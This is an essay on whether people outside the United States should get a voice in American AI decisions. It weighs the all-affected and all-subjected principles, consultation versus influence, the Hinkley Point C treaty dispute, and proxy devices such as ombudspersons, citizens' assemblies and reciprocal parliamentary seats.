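# Proxy representatives and global citizens' assemblies as a voice for non-citizens in decisions about AI

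## Who is left out of decisions about American AI

Proxy representatives, ombudspersons and global citizens' assemblies are ways to give people a voice, though not a vote, in decisions by another country's government or companies that affect them. The case for using them in AI starts from the fact that a small number of American companies and agencies direct much of the world's most advanced AI development, while people almost everywhere use the results or feel their effects. Only American citizens elect the government that could overrule the companies.

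### Who decides, and about what

This section uses "US AI project" to mean the development of advanced AI directed from the United States, whether by the government, by companies or by both together. At the end of 2026, it is best described as directed by both. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build and sell the leading models. The government's flagship programme is the Genesis Mission, which the president launched in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific problems and which the Energy Department leads. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that by July 2026 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the mission across 278 projects. In October, Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others put $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits into its consortium, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*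 (Wilkinson, 2026). Regulation is deliberately light. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) describes the vice president praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Four kinds of decision in this arrangement reach well beyond American borders.

- How models behave. Company staff choose what a model will help with and what it will refuse, and a user in Nairobi gets whatever they chose.
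- Who gets access. A company can withhold a model from a country or a customer, and the government can order it to.
- Military use. The armed forces and their suppliers settle what AI may do in intelligence and war, and most of the people on the receiving end live abroad.
- How the gains are shared. On its site *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* the administration predicts that whoever builds the largest AI ecosystem will "set the global standards and reap the economic and security rewards", and it promises a golden age "for the American people". It makes no such promise to anyone else.

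The clearest case so far concerns access. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to ensure compliance. The order even covered the company's foreign employees, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026).

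Mythos 5 finds flaws in software at an expert level, which makes it useful to both defenders and attackers. Earlier that month Anthropic had given it to a few Korean organisations, including the Korea Internet & Security Agency, SK Telecom and Samsung Electronics, but all of them lost access. Two days later, a science ministry official in Seoul was still "verifying the facts" (Nam, 2026, *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*). On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions (The Business Times, 2026, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations*).

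### Citizens, residents and outsiders

A citizen is a legal member of a state, and in the United States only citizens may vote in federal elections. A resident lives in a country and under its laws, with or without citizenship. An outsider is someone affected by a state's or company's decision who is neither a citizen nor a resident of the country where the decision is made.

Suppose a nurse in Nairobi checks drug doses with an American chatbot, and an analyst in Seoul was using Mythos 5 to look for security holes in Korean networks. Neither can vote for the president or Congress, who control the Commerce Department. A company's directors answer to its shareholders, who vote in proportion to the shares they hold. As customers, the nurse and the analyst can stop paying. Anthropic received the June order and acted on it the same day, which left no time for anyone to object.

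Their only remaining option is for their own governments to bargain with Washington. Lim Jong-in, a cybersecurity professor whom Nam interviewed, advised Korea to use its strength in chip manufacturing to win a place among the trusted countries. That is sensible advice for Korea, but Kenya has no chip industry on that scale, so the nurse's chances depend on a government with far less to offer.

### Two principles about who should have a say

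Many decisions affect people who have no part in making them. The usual objection rests on the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision significantly affects should have a say in it. The principle descends from a maxim of Roman law that what touches all similarly must be approved by all. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave it its modern form in 1970 and saw at once that it might give foreigners a say. Fung and Gray (2024) recall in *The All-Affected Principle* that a Latin American friend of Dahl's suggested, half seriously, that his people should take part in US elections because the results had such profound consequences for his country.

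Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows.

1. Every person has an equal moral claim to direct their own life.
2. When someone else's decision significantly affects a person's important interests, that person loses some of this direction unless they can influence the decision.
3. So everyone whose important interests a decision significantly affects should have a say in it.
4. Some decisions in US AI projects significantly affect the important interests of outsiders.
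5. So those outsiders should have a say in those decisions.

Premise 4 is an empirical claim, and the Korean case only partly supports it. The Korean organisations had had Mythos 5 for less than two weeks, so they can hardly have come to depend on it, but they did lose the chance to find their own weak points before an attacker did. The premise seems more secure for military use, where the lives of people abroad can be at stake.

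Most philosophical objections target the step from 2 to 3. Robert Nozick imagined four men proposing to one woman. Her answer affects all of them deeply, yet nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Fung (2013), in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, responds by narrowing the principle to organisations whose decisions "regularly or deeply" affect a person's important interests. The narrower principle lets the woman decide for herself but still covers governments and, explicitly, private corporations.

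Anna Stilz raises a harder objection in the volume that Fung and Gray edited. She argues that a people governs itself when its members share priorities and act on them, and that giving influence to outsiders who do not share those priorities undermines self-government. Her objection is much weaker when applied to an order whose entire purpose was to decide what foreigners may do than when applied to giving foreigners a say in how American schools use AI, where it has force.

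The rival all-subjected principle holds that people are owed a say in a decision if its rules bind them, not merely if it affects them. It rests on the idea that coercion needs a special justification, because a state that forces people to obey rules they had no part in making treats them as mere subjects. On this view, making people's lives harder without coercing them is different and perhaps less serious.

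The two principles lead to different conclusions about the June order. Under the all-affected principle, the analyst in Seoul has a claim, and so perhaps do the people whose banks and hospitals run on the networks she protects. Under a narrow reading of the all-subjected principle, she has none, because the order bound Anthropic and required nothing of her. That principle would include a Korean engineer working for Anthropic in San Francisco, because he lives under American law.

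A wider reading of the all-subjected principle might include her. Arash Abizadeh has argued that people kept out by a border are subject to the coercion that enforces it, and an order that excludes people by nationality seems similar to a border. But Koenig-Archibugi (2016), in *How to diagnose democratic deficits in global politics*, points out that if what matters is a decision-maker's capacity to coerce, this can be very hard to distinguish from the capacity to affect people's interests in general. The all-subjected principle is therefore clearer than the all-affected principle only on the narrow reading, which gives most outsiders no grounds for complaint about most AI decisions.

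### Why borders seemed to settle the matter

Democracies mostly define their electorates by territory, with some exceptions. For example, an American who has lived in Nairobi for decades can still vote for Congress, but a Kenyan who has lived in Boston for as long cannot. The political philosopher Robert Goodin has asked why anyone thought defining electorates by territory was a good idea. His answer appears in Fung and Gray (2024), *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*.

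Goodin argues that living near one another mattered only because it made four other things likely: that people would deal with each other often, over a wide range of matters, deeply, and with near certainty. Where those four conditions hold, people have good reason to decide things jointly. Each cares what the others do, so all can gain by taking one another's preferences into account, and standing rules take less effort than negotiating every dispute afresh. Goodin pictures a country sealed off from the world, such as Japan just before Commodore Perry's ships arrived, where nearness, affectedness and subjection would all pick out the same people. Once states and firms can act at a distance, the three no longer pick out the same people, and nearness becomes a poor guide to whether the four conditions hold.

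The nurse in Nairobi may well consult an American model more often, and on more subjects, than an American consults anyone in the next county. On frequency and range, Goodin's test seems to favour her. But his first reason for joint decisions assumes that each side has an interest in what the other does, and the company has very little interest in what she does, though its actions matter a good deal to her.

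Sean Gray's chapter in the same volume addresses this imbalance. He imagines the United States considering, then dropping, a law that would send heavy pollution into Canada. No Canadian has been harmed, but something is still wrong because the United States could pass the law whenever it liked. Canadians can object to that one-sided power whether or not anyone uses it. On this view, the Korean complaint would have stood even if Washington had restored everyone's access on 26 June, because the department that switched the models off could do so again. Gray's argument gives outsiders a better case than Goodin's does, at least for AI, because it does not require them to matter to the people who decide.

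### A vote for everyone on everything?

The main objection to the all-affected principle is that it would give virtually everyone in the world a vote on virtually everything. Goodin himself supplied the argument in 2007, and Koenig-Archibugi sets out the steps. Whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, which depends on who takes part, so nobody can use "those actually affected" to pick the participants in advance. Goodin concluded that the only coherent course is to include everyone whom any possible decision, on any possible agenda, might affect. Billions of new voters would then vastly outnumber the American electorate, and each person's influence would shrink to almost nothing. A critique titled *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's reading as the only coherent one but draws the opposite conclusion, that a principle that includes everybody cannot be used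 to draw boundaries.

Fung offers one reply, which is that the circularity is not fatal because the group of participants does not have to be fixed for all time. If one town starts building power plants whose fumes drift over the next, the neighbours gain a claim to be included, and the group should widen then.

Koenig-Archibugi observes that early decisions narrow later ones. Once somebody has settled the large question, the remaining choices affect fewer people, whom researchers can identify. In the June case, the large question was whether to sort users by nationality at all. Once that was decided, the order in which American firms got the model back mattered little to anyone in Seoul. If this is right, outsiders' claims are strongest while the government or a company is still choosing its general policy.

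For the devices examined in later sections, the most important reply is that people can have a say without having a vote. Mark Warren argues that the objection seems absurd only because it assumes that everyone affected is owed an equal vote. People also exert influence by arguing in public, organising, protesting, going to court and having advocates speak for them, and the amount of influence they are owed can rise with what they have at stake. Warren counts only stakes that bear on people's ability to develop and govern their own lives. This limit excludes an intruder's loss of a hacking tool, which matters here because the June order reportedly followed fears that a China-linked group had got hold of Mythos. Such an intruder is affected, but not in an interest that Warren's version protects.

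The reply has a price. Gray, who finds the graded version more attractive than the worldwide electorate, complains that it leaves too much undefined. No formula fixes how much voice a Korean security agency should have beside a Kenyan nurse, so somebody must judge case by case, and in practice that somebody is likely to be the American decision-maker. Many of the powers on Warren's list also rest on rights that a person's own state guarantees, which is little help when the decision is taken in Washington or San Francisco. Goodin, for his part, still wants votes. He would create a new tier of government, limited to cross-border matters, in which everyone affected elects representatives. Nobody is building one for AI, and the proposals now on the table are a good deal more modest:

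- A proxy representative has a role in a decision in order to speak for people who cannot take part themselves.
- An ombudsperson receives complaints, investigates them, and recommends or orders a remedy.
- A global citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lot from around the world, who learn about an issue over several weeks and write recommendations.
- A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people before and after they receive a briefing and discuss the issue in small groups.
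- A company consultation asks members of the public, sometimes in many countries, how the company's AI should behave.

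## The difference between influence, consultation and cover

None of these devices gives outsiders a vote, so their value depends on whether what people say through them changes what an American company or agency does. People's input has influence if the decider would have decided differently without it. In a consultation, a decider asks people for their views but keeps the power to decide. Consultative cover means citing a consultation that had no influence as evidence that a decision was legitimate.

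Influence and consultation can each occur without the other. Protesters sometimes change a policy even though nobody asked their opinion, and a ministry can collect thousands of comments and then do what it had already planned. If the ministry never mentions the comments again, it has wasted people's time but has not used the consultation as cover. A consultation serves as cover only if somebody cites it to defend the decision, and that person may sincerely believe that it influenced the outcome.

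The terms apply to one decision at a time. Suppose a panel persuades a company to reword its model's refusals but has no effect on whether the company releases the model. If the company then cites the panel to defend the release, the panel is cover for that decision, even though it influenced the wording of the refusals.

### Why influence is hard to observe

Measuring influence requires comparing what the decider did with what it would have done without the input, which nobody can observe. A decider that adopts a proposal may have agreed with it all along, may be adopting only proposals that require no sacrifice, or may have been under pressure from a regulator to make the same change. Influence can also be hidden, because a company that expects a hostile panel may soften its plans before the panel meets, and the panel then appears to have changed nothing.

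An invented example shows how misleading an adoption rate can be. An AI company consults people in 30 countries about how it should treat users outside the United States. The participants make 20 proposals and the company adopts 12, then says in a press release that it accepted 60% of what the public asked for. But a planning document written a month before the consultation already contains 10 of the 12. On this evidence, the consultation added only 2 of the 20 proposals (10%) to the company's plans. A more revealing measure excludes the 10 proposals already planned and shows that the company accepted 2 of the 10 that asked for something new.

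Even the figure of 2 is uncertain. If European regulators were about to require one of the two new measures, the consultation accounts for only 1. If the finance department was about to cut 3 of the planned measures but kept them because participants had asked for them, the consultation accounts for 5. Counting also treats all proposals as equal. The two the company accepted might be a Swahili help page and an annual summary of complaints, while the eight it refused might include 90 days' notice before it withdraws a model from a country. The nurse in Nairobi would probably give up the help page and the summary to get the notice.

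The ten matches have some value because they suggest that the company's plans suited the people it asked. But this is agreement rather than influence, and it lasts only as long as the company keeps the same opinion. Gray made the same complaint about Canadians who depend on American restraint. The press release becomes cover when it presents all 12 adoptions as proof that the public shaped the policy. An honest release would say that ten measures were already planned and two were new, and explain why the company refused the other eight.

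Some scholars think that counting adopted proposals misses an assembly's main effect. Nicole Curato and Marit Böker argue that a mini-public, a group chosen by lot to resemble a population, should improve the public debate around it as well as policy. In *Analysing the Global Assembly's influence*, Conway-Lamb, Chalaye and colleagues (2025) look for three effects: whether the group clarifies a polarised debate, whether the wider public accepts it, and whether it leaves institutions and citizens better able to deliberate. These effects are real, but a company could point to any of them while refusing every proposal it disliked. In this report, "influence" therefore means influence on a decision unless the text says otherwise.

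### Five questions to ask of any consultation

Outsiders will rarely see the planning document that the example depends on, but they can more often find out how a consultation works. Five questions about how it works help to estimate whether it could have had influence.

1. Who set the question? A company that asks how its model should phrase a refusal will not learn whether people wanted the model at all.
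2. Was the decision still open? Money spent, contracts signed and public promises can close a decision long before its official date.
3. Must the decider answer? A duty to give reasons for each refusal does not compel anyone to accept a proposal, but it makes proposals harder to ignore and leaves a record for others to check.
4. Can the body delay or overrule the decision? Even a short delay gives governments and journalists time to act, which the Koreans did not have in June.
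5. Who can abolish the body? If the decider can, members have a reason to avoid annoying it.

A clear "no" to the second question rules out influence on that decision, though perhaps not on later ones. Answers to the other four only make influence more or less likely, since an adviser with no formal power can be very persuasive and a body with a veto may never dare to use it.

### The Democracy Levels

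*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025), a position paper whose 14 authors include two Meta researchers, provides a more detailed scale. Its Democracy Levels framework, modelled on the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars, grades how much power a "unilateral authority", such as a company or a regulator, has handed to a democratic process. A process counts as democratic if its participants are in some sense equal at an essential stage of the decision. The table uses the paper's example, rules on how far an AI system may go in persuading people.

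| Level | Role of the democratic process | What happens to the rules on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | The company writes them alone. |
| L1 | Informs | The company holds a process when it wishes, chooses the topic, and interprets the recommendations as it sees fit. |
| L2 | Specifies | The process produces finished rules. They take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them under a procedure or criteria fixed beforehand. |
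| L3 | Binds | The company must apply the rules unless a procedure fixed beforehand finds them infeasible. |
| L4 | Starts automatically | The company commits in advance to a binding process whenever a certain condition arises, such as the deployment of a new model. |
| L5 | Governs itself | Democratic bodies that check one another also decide when and how to reopen the rules. |

At L1, the public's rules take effect only if the company acts, whereas at L2 they take effect unless the company vetoes them. L3 removes the veto, but the company can still avoid unwelcome answers by never asking the public again. L4 removes that option, and L5 takes away the company's control over the procedure.

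One organisation can be at different levels for different decisions. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts, is at L4 for individual posts but at L1 for its broader policy opinions. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI exercise of 2023 asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for a model. Anthropic merged duplicates, altered some wording and trained a research model on the result. It later used one of the clauses in training a model that it released. Ovadya and colleagues place the exercise at L1. They suggest it could have reached L2 if Anthropic had decided in advance how it would edit the principles and on what grounds it would reject them.

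The paper does not recommend L5 for everything, since a company that commits itself to the verdict of a badly informed or manipulated panel may end up with worse rules. It therefore adds 13 qualities to check, including whether participants are representative and informed, whether the authority can legally bind itself, and whether outside watchdogs are paying attention. The level alone is not enough. The Oversight Board, for example, has real power over posts, but Meta did not design it to represent anyone democratically.

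The framework has two gaps for outsiders. It grades formal power, so a panel whose advice the company always follows and one whose advice it always ignores both sit at L1. The levels also do not depend on which public takes part, so a system made up entirely of Americans could reach L5, a great advance for American democracy, without giving the analyst in Seoul any say.

The paper also makes the case to companies that democratic processes bring legitimacy and cost less than regulation or a loss of public trust. That may well be true, but a company that mainly wants legitimacy has a reason to stop at L1, where it gets some of the benefit and gives up no power. The levels seem designed with this danger in mind, because one of their purposes is to expose organisations that claim to be more democratic than they are.

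### Coupling: how closely to tie a body to the decider

The levels measure a body's power over the decider, but the decider's power over the body matters just as much. Political scientists call the link between body and decider "coupling". The idea comes from 2012 work by Jane Mansbridge and colleagues on "deliberative systems". No single forum can do all the reasoning that a democracy needs, so parliaments, the press, campaign groups and mini-publics divide the work. In the 2012 definition, quoted by Conway-Lamb and colleagues, each part of a well-coupled system would "consider reasons and proposals generated in other parts".

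If the link is absent or too weak, officials neglect the citizens' recommendations, because they have no duty to read them and face no consequences for ignoring them.

An assembly tied too closely to a decision-maker risks being captured. If a company pays for an assembly, picks its topic, supplies the expert speakers and decides each year whether to hold another, organisers who want to be back next year will learn which recommendations the company likes. Before long the assembly repeats the company's views, and a mistake the company made at the start goes uncorrected because the people who might have noticed it heard only the company's side. Mansbridge and colleagues therefore prefer loose coupling, which lets the two sides exchange arguments while each stays independent.

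Carolyn Hendriks added in 2016 that institutions can design these links, and that their direction matters as well as their strength. She studied an Australian mini-public on energy that had a formal one-way link to a parliamentary committee. Committee members could change their minds after reading the citizens' recommendations, but the citizens had no chance to change theirs after hearing from the committee. A two-way link lets citizens fix a proposal when they learn that it is illegal or very expensive, instead of seeing it rejected. Hendriks recommends such links with several institutions at once. This is harder to arrange globally, where no central authority makes the decisions. The 2021 Global Assembly on climate, for example, had to present its conclusions at COP26, a summit of governments.

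A body can have power over a decision-maker without depending on it, as when a court binds a government that has no say in the court's judgments. This distinction resolves most of the apparent conflict between the two frameworks, in which Ovadya and colleagues treat binding power as a higher level and Mansbridge and colleagues warn against tight links. The worst combination for outsiders is a body that depends on a company for its money and existence but has no power over it. The first and fifth questions are meant to detect that dependence.

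### A hard case: Hinkley Point C

The Espoo Convention is a treaty that requires a government to consult its neighbours when a project may have significant environmental effects across the border. It is a hard case for the definitions because the duty to consult is legally binding, a committee reviews whether governments comply, and the people it protects are outsiders.

Britain approved Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station on the Bristol Channel about 150 miles from the Irish coast, on 19 March 2013. According to Energy Voice, the convention's committee warned Britain that it had failed to notify countries where an accident, however unlikely, could spread fallout. The Consultation Institute's *UN asks UK to suspend work on Hinkley Point* reports that by 2016 the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which oversees the convention, had concluded that Britain had not met its obligation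 to discuss the possible effects of an accident with its neighbours.

The British government replied that its precautions ruled such an accident out, so there was nothing to consult about. According to the Consultation Institute, British courts agreed and dismissed an Irish claim that went as far as the Supreme Court. The dispute was about who judges a small chance of a very large harm. If the developer's government decides, a duty to consult disappears whenever that government is confident the project is safe. The same problem would arise under any treaty on dangerous AI, since a developer that thought its model unsafe would presumably not release it.

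The remedies came slowly. In March 2017 the UN commission said that Britain should consider refraining from further work on the site. That June the treaty's members met in Minsk and postponed their decision on compliance. The EU regretted the delay in statements collected in the Council of the European Union's *Espoo Convention* (2017). In July the British energy ministry wrote to Germany. In the letter, BEIS's *Espoo Implementation Committee Recommendations* (2017), the ministry denied any breach but enclosed environmental information, gave Germany 12 weeks to comment, and promised to publish a response to any substantial issues. In February 2019, nearly six years after the approval, the members adopted a decision on Britain's compliance by a three-quarters vote. According to the Council of the European Union's *Espoo Convention* (2019), such decisions bind all members.

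Germans also complained under the Aarhus Convention, a separate treaty that gives rights to the public directly. Sylvia Kotting-Uhl, a Green member of the German parliament, did so in the summer of 2013, before Britain had agreed commercial terms with EDF, the plant's French developer. The Aarhus committee took until June 2017 to find in her favour, whereas a prompt ruling might have come while the deal was still being negotiated. According to the Consultation Institute's *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention*, the committee held that Britain had not given the German public "a reasonable chance to learn about the proposed activity" and take part.

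None of this stopped the building. By November 2024 Suffolk County Council (2024) was publishing a study of the site at peak construction.

The five questions help to explain why. The ministry set the question in 2017 and limited it to effects across the border, leaving out whether to build. By then the decision had been closed for more than four years. The ministry promised to answer, but only on substantial issues. Germany could not delay or overrule anything, and if scientific evidence revealed serious effects abroad, the ministry undertook only to "look at how the regulatory regime might address" them. The arrangement does well only on the fifth question, because Britain cannot abolish the convention or its committee, although it could withdraw from the treaty.

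So the 2017 exercise was a consultation with almost no chance of influencing the approval. It was not cover, because the letter did not cite it to defend the approval. It would have become cover if a minister had later cited Germany's comments as proof that Britain had consulted its neighbours properly.

The treaty seems to have had more effect on the plants that came next. According to the July 2017 letter, British planners wrote to Germany about Wylfa Newydd, a proposed nuclear station in Wales, before the developer had applied for permission. Britain notified Ireland about Sizewell C, in Suffolk, in July 2020, two years before it gave consent, and Ireland held a nationwide consultation, according to Wicklow County Council's *Decision on the Development Consent Application*. Britain notified Austria too, and Environment Agency Austria drew up questions and preliminary recommendations.

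The binding vote of 2019 cannot explain the Wylfa letter, which came earlier. The committee's criticism, bad publicity or legal caution may have prompted it. The change was to procedure, and foreigners got to speak while the decision was still open. Britain's approval of Sizewell C does not show whether anything they said altered the project.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) lists Canada but not the United States as a member of the Espoo Convention, so in Gray's example the United States could plan its pollution without any duty under the treaty to notify Canada. The convention also covers only environmental effects. An American data centre might cause environmental harm across a border, but the treaty would not cover the loss of Mythos 5 in Seoul even if the United States joined.

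## Proxy representatives for people outside the country

The Irish and German critics of Hinkley Point C could write to the British government, but nobody took part in the decision on their behalf. A proxy representative would take part for people in their position, perhaps through a seat in a parliament, a place on a company's board, or a right to address a regulator before it rules.

It matters who gives a proxy the role, who can remove them, and how they learn what the people they speak for want. Suppose the Commerce Department appointed a retired American diplomat to speak for foreign users of AI models. The department could dismiss her if she caused it trouble. She might rely on embassy reports to learn what the analyst in Seoul wants, or she might never find out. If Korean users elected her, they could also vote her out, which would give her a reason to ask them what they want.

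### Trustees, surrogates and self-appointed representatives

A trustee holds power and uses it as they judge best for other people, as a guardian does for a child. A proxy usually has only a part in a decision that somebody else controls. OpenAI claimed to be a trustee for everyone when it wrote in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." But humanity did not choose OpenAI's directors and cannot dismiss them.

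The political scientist Jane Mansbridge, in *Rethinking Representation* (2003), uses the term "surrogate representation" for legislators speaking for people outside their own districts. Her example is Barney Frank, an openly gay congressman from Massachusetts who saw himself as representing gay people across the country. A gay man in Ohio could not vote for Frank, but he could donate to his campaign. Foreign nationals cannot do even that, because federal law bars them from donating to American candidates.

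Some legislators already act as proxies for foreigners. Koenig-Archibugi's *Europeanising parliaments or parliamentarising Europe?* cites research by Lucy Kinski showing that members of national parliaments in the EU often claim to speak for citizens of other member states. This is more common in some countries than in others, so it seems to depend on how members understand their parliament's job.

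Self-appointed representatives claim to speak for a group without being elected. The standard example is Oxfam, which campaigns for poor people in debates about trade and aid. The political theorist Laura Montanaro named her book *Who Elected Oxfam?* after the usual complaint, but she defends such organisations on two conditions. They must bring in people whom a decision affects and existing institutions leave out, and those people must have some way to authorise them and hold them to account. The second condition is difficult to meet because a coffee farmer in Ethiopia who dislikes a campaign can't withdraw a donation in protest, as a donor in Oxford can.

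The table adds two types. Virtual representation is an eighteenth-century doctrine that a parliament can represent people who elect none of its members. Reciprocal seats are places that two countries reserve in their parliaments for members elected by each other's citizens.

| Type | Who authorises | Who can remove | How they learn what people want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee | A founder, court or government | Usually the same authority | By judging people's interests for them |
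| Surrogate | Voters in the surrogate's own district | The same voters | From letters, campaigners and shared experience |
| Self-appointed | Nobody at first, supporters later | Nobody, though donors and members can leave | From fieldwork and local partners |
| Virtual | Voters elsewhere | The same voters | By assuming that interests coincide |
| Reciprocal seat | Outsiders, by election | Outsiders, at the next election | By campaigning for their votes |

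### Virtual representation and the American colonies

In 1765 Parliament passed the Stamp Act, which taxed printed paper and legal documents in American colonies that elected nobody to Parliament. Thomas Whately, a Treasury official who had worked on the act, defended Parliament's right to tax the colonies in *The Regulations Lately Made*. His argument was roughly as follows.

1. Nine-tenths of the people of Britain cannot vote, and large towns such as Manchester and Birmingham have no members of their own.
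2. Parliament represents these people all the same, because every member has a duty to the whole nation and not only to the voters who sent him.
3. The colonists are British subjects in the same position as the people of Manchester.
4. So Parliament represents the colonists too, and may tax them.

James Otis of Massachusetts rejected the comparison with Manchester, saying that if Manchester had no members, it ought to have some. Daniel Dulany, a Maryland lawyer, accepted that virtual representation might work inside Britain. A member who voted to tax Manchester was also taxing his own voters and himself, so non-voters there had some protection. But a tax on America need not cost English voters anything, so the third premise was false. Such a tax might even be popular in England, since money raised in Maryland was money that Parliament did not have to raise at home.

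Dulany's reply supplies a test for decisions about AI, which is whether a decision also affects people who can punish the decider. If a company makes its chatbot refuse questions about drug doses, nurses in Boston will complain, and a nurse in Nairobi may benefit without doing anything. Their interests don't match perfectly, because she treats diseases that are rare in Boston and may prefer to ask in Swahili. The June order fails the test because it singled out foreign nationals. When Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, its American customers briefly had the same complaint as its Korean ones, but that ended with the arrangement of 26 June, which restored Mythos 5 to trusted American institutions and not to the Koreans. Military use abroad fails the test most badly, since the people it is used against have almost nothing at stake in common with American voters.

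Parliament repealed the Stamp Act in March 1766, after colonial boycotts had hurt British merchants and the merchants had petitioned for repeal. The colonists got people in Britain to speak for them only by threatening those people's incomes. The repeal also left in place the one-sided power that Gray objects to. On the day of the repeal, Parliament passed the Declaratory Act, which asserted its power to bind the colonies "in all cases whatsoever".

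The colonists mostly were not asking for seats in Parliament, which is a harder problem for today's reformers. In a circular letter of 1768, the Massachusetts House of Representatives wrote that it would prefer taxation without consent to any representation that Parliament could offer. It argued that full and equal representation across an ocean was impracticable and that even partial representation would be very expensive. Having a few members whom the rest could always outvote would also have weakened the colonists' complaint that they were taxed without their consent.

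Anyone who offers outsiders a handful of seats has to explain why they should accept what Massachusetts refused. One possible reason is that Massachusetts had an alternative, because its own assembly could levy its taxes and the colonists wanted Parliament to leave it alone. Kenya's parliament can regulate how Kenyans use an American model, but it cannot decide how an American company builds the model or whether the US government lets Kenyans use it. The nurse in Nairobi may therefore gain more from a weak voice in Washington than a Boston merchant would have gained from one in London.

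### Boudou's case for using national institutions

The political theorist Benjamin Boudou wants states to represent foreigners within their existing institutions. In *A parliament for non-citizens*, he describes his project as covering people whose interests democracies neglect, "whether they be residents or not". *Representing non-citizens* (Boudou 2023) presents representation within nation-states as the realistic way to carry out the all-affected principle.

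1. A state owes a justification to the outsiders whose interests its decisions affect.
2. It can justify itself to them only if someone puts their interests forward when it decides.
3. Representatives can do this without the outsiders joining the electorate.
4. Representation of this kind leaves citizens with a bounded political community, which defenders of the state value.
5. So states should represent affected outsiders, and can begin with partial measures.

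He assesses four such measures: reciprocal representation, ombudspersons, self-appointed representatives, and deliberative and advocacy groups. He regards them as first steps that a country can take one at a time, and as an alternative to choosing between giving foreigners a full national vote and giving them nothing.

Two of the steps need more support, and Boudou's conference paper *In Defense of the All-Affected Principle* provides some. The first step seems to include everyone, but Boudou replies that interests concern needs rather than wants, so security, health and education take priority. On this ranking, the nurse and the analyst both have strong claims, while a man in Lyon who uses the same chatbot to write birthday poems has hardly any claim.

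The fourth step answers the objection that foreign representatives undermine self-government. Boudou distinguishes two meanings of self-determination. The first is that nobody interferes with a people's choices, which a Korean voice in an American decision would violate. The second is that no people dominates another. Under this meaning, Americans' right to govern themselves does not include a right to control others without answering to them, so shared authority over some decisions is acceptable. The dispute with Stilz is largely about which meaning is correct. Boudou's, the second, seems better for an order about what foreigners may use, though a defender of the first could say that Mythos 5 was made in America and that Americans may decide whom to share it with.

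The third step depends heavily on which measure a country chooses, and the more feasible measures give outsiders less control over who represents them. Advocacy groups and self-appointed representatives already exist and need nobody's permission, but outsiders have little power to choose or remove them. Reciprocal seats would give outsiders that power, but no country has adopted them.

### How reciprocal seats would work

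Niesen's *Re-Inventing the Wheel?* traces the idea of representing foreigners in a national legislature to Jeremy Bentham, who in 1789 suggested that the English and French legislatures exchange a few members to reduce hostility between the two countries. In 1822 Bentham proposed that a parliament choose a few foreign members itself, who could speak and propose motions but not vote. Philippe Schmitter revived the exchange in 1997, proposing that neighbouring countries swap two or three non-voting members to give early warning of policies that might do harm across the border.

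Joachim Blatter, a political scientist at the University of Lucerne, adds an election and a vote. His scheme has six steps, set out in his contribution to *Let me vote in your country* (Blatter 2019) and his later reply to critics.

1. Two or more states sign a "joint declaration of interdependence" and offer one another's citizens a limited second citizenship.
2. Citizens who want it register with the other state. They declare that its policies affect them or that joint rules bind them, and they accept those rules and some responsibility for how the shared system works.
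3. Those who register can vote for a few special seats in the other state's parliament, and can stand for them. The host country's ordinary parties may nominate candidates.
4. Each partner reserves the same share of seats. If one sets aside 5 of 500, a partner with a parliament of 300 sets aside 3.
5. The special members debate, introduce bills and question the government on the same terms as other members.
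6. To vote on a bill, they must explain how it would bind or affect the people who elected them. The host country's members can refuse, but they must give reasons.

Only one of the two versions includes the sixth step. In the other, special members can vote without asking permission, but each represents more people than a national member does.

Ludvig Beckman objected that outsiders have no real share in power if the hosts can always shut them out. Blatter's *Response to commentators* answers with a rule that makes refusal harder. The hosts may refuse only if the percentage of them who vote to refuse is higher than the percentage of special members who ask for a vote. Blatter says the hosts would have to be unanimous if all the special members asked, though under the rule as stated even a unanimous vote would only tie, which is not enough to refuse. The rule gives outsiders a great deal of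 power, but only when they agree among themselves.

### Twenty-two seats in the House of Representatives

Blatter designed the scheme with Europe in mind, but *Intergovernmentalism and the crisis of representative democracy* (Blatter and Schulz, 2022) mentions Canada and the United States as a possible pair. Blatter's illustrative share of 1% would be about 4 of the 435 voting seats in the House of Representatives, and a larger share of 5% would be about 22.

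If the House added those 22 seats to represent everyone outside the country, nearly eight billion people, each special member would represent about 360 million people. That is more than the population of the United States, and an average American district has about 760,000 people. In proportion to population, Kenya would get about a sixth of a member and South Korea about a seventh.

With 457 members voting, a bill needs 229 votes. The number of Americans who must support it depends on what the special members do.

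| How the 22 vote | American yes votes needed, out of 435 |
|---|---|
| They do not vote | 218 |
| 22 yes | 207 |
| 15 yes, 7 no | 214 |
| 7 yes, 15 no | 222 |
| 22 no | 229 |

If everyone votes and the 22 special members vote together, they decide any question on which the margin among the Americans is 21 votes or fewer. If they split 15 to 7, they decide only questions on which that margin is 7 or fewer. Blatter wants the special members to follow their parties instead of forming national delegations, so splits like 15 to 7 would probably be common.

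Votes are sometimes that close. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and 22 outsiders could easily have defeated it. They would have made no difference in March 2024, when the House voted 352 to 65 to force the sale of TikTok's American business. The budget bill also shows how little one chamber can settle, because the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The June order never reached a vote in either chamber. Special members could have demanded an explanation or introduced a bill to reverse it, but the model would have stayed off in Seoul in the meantime.

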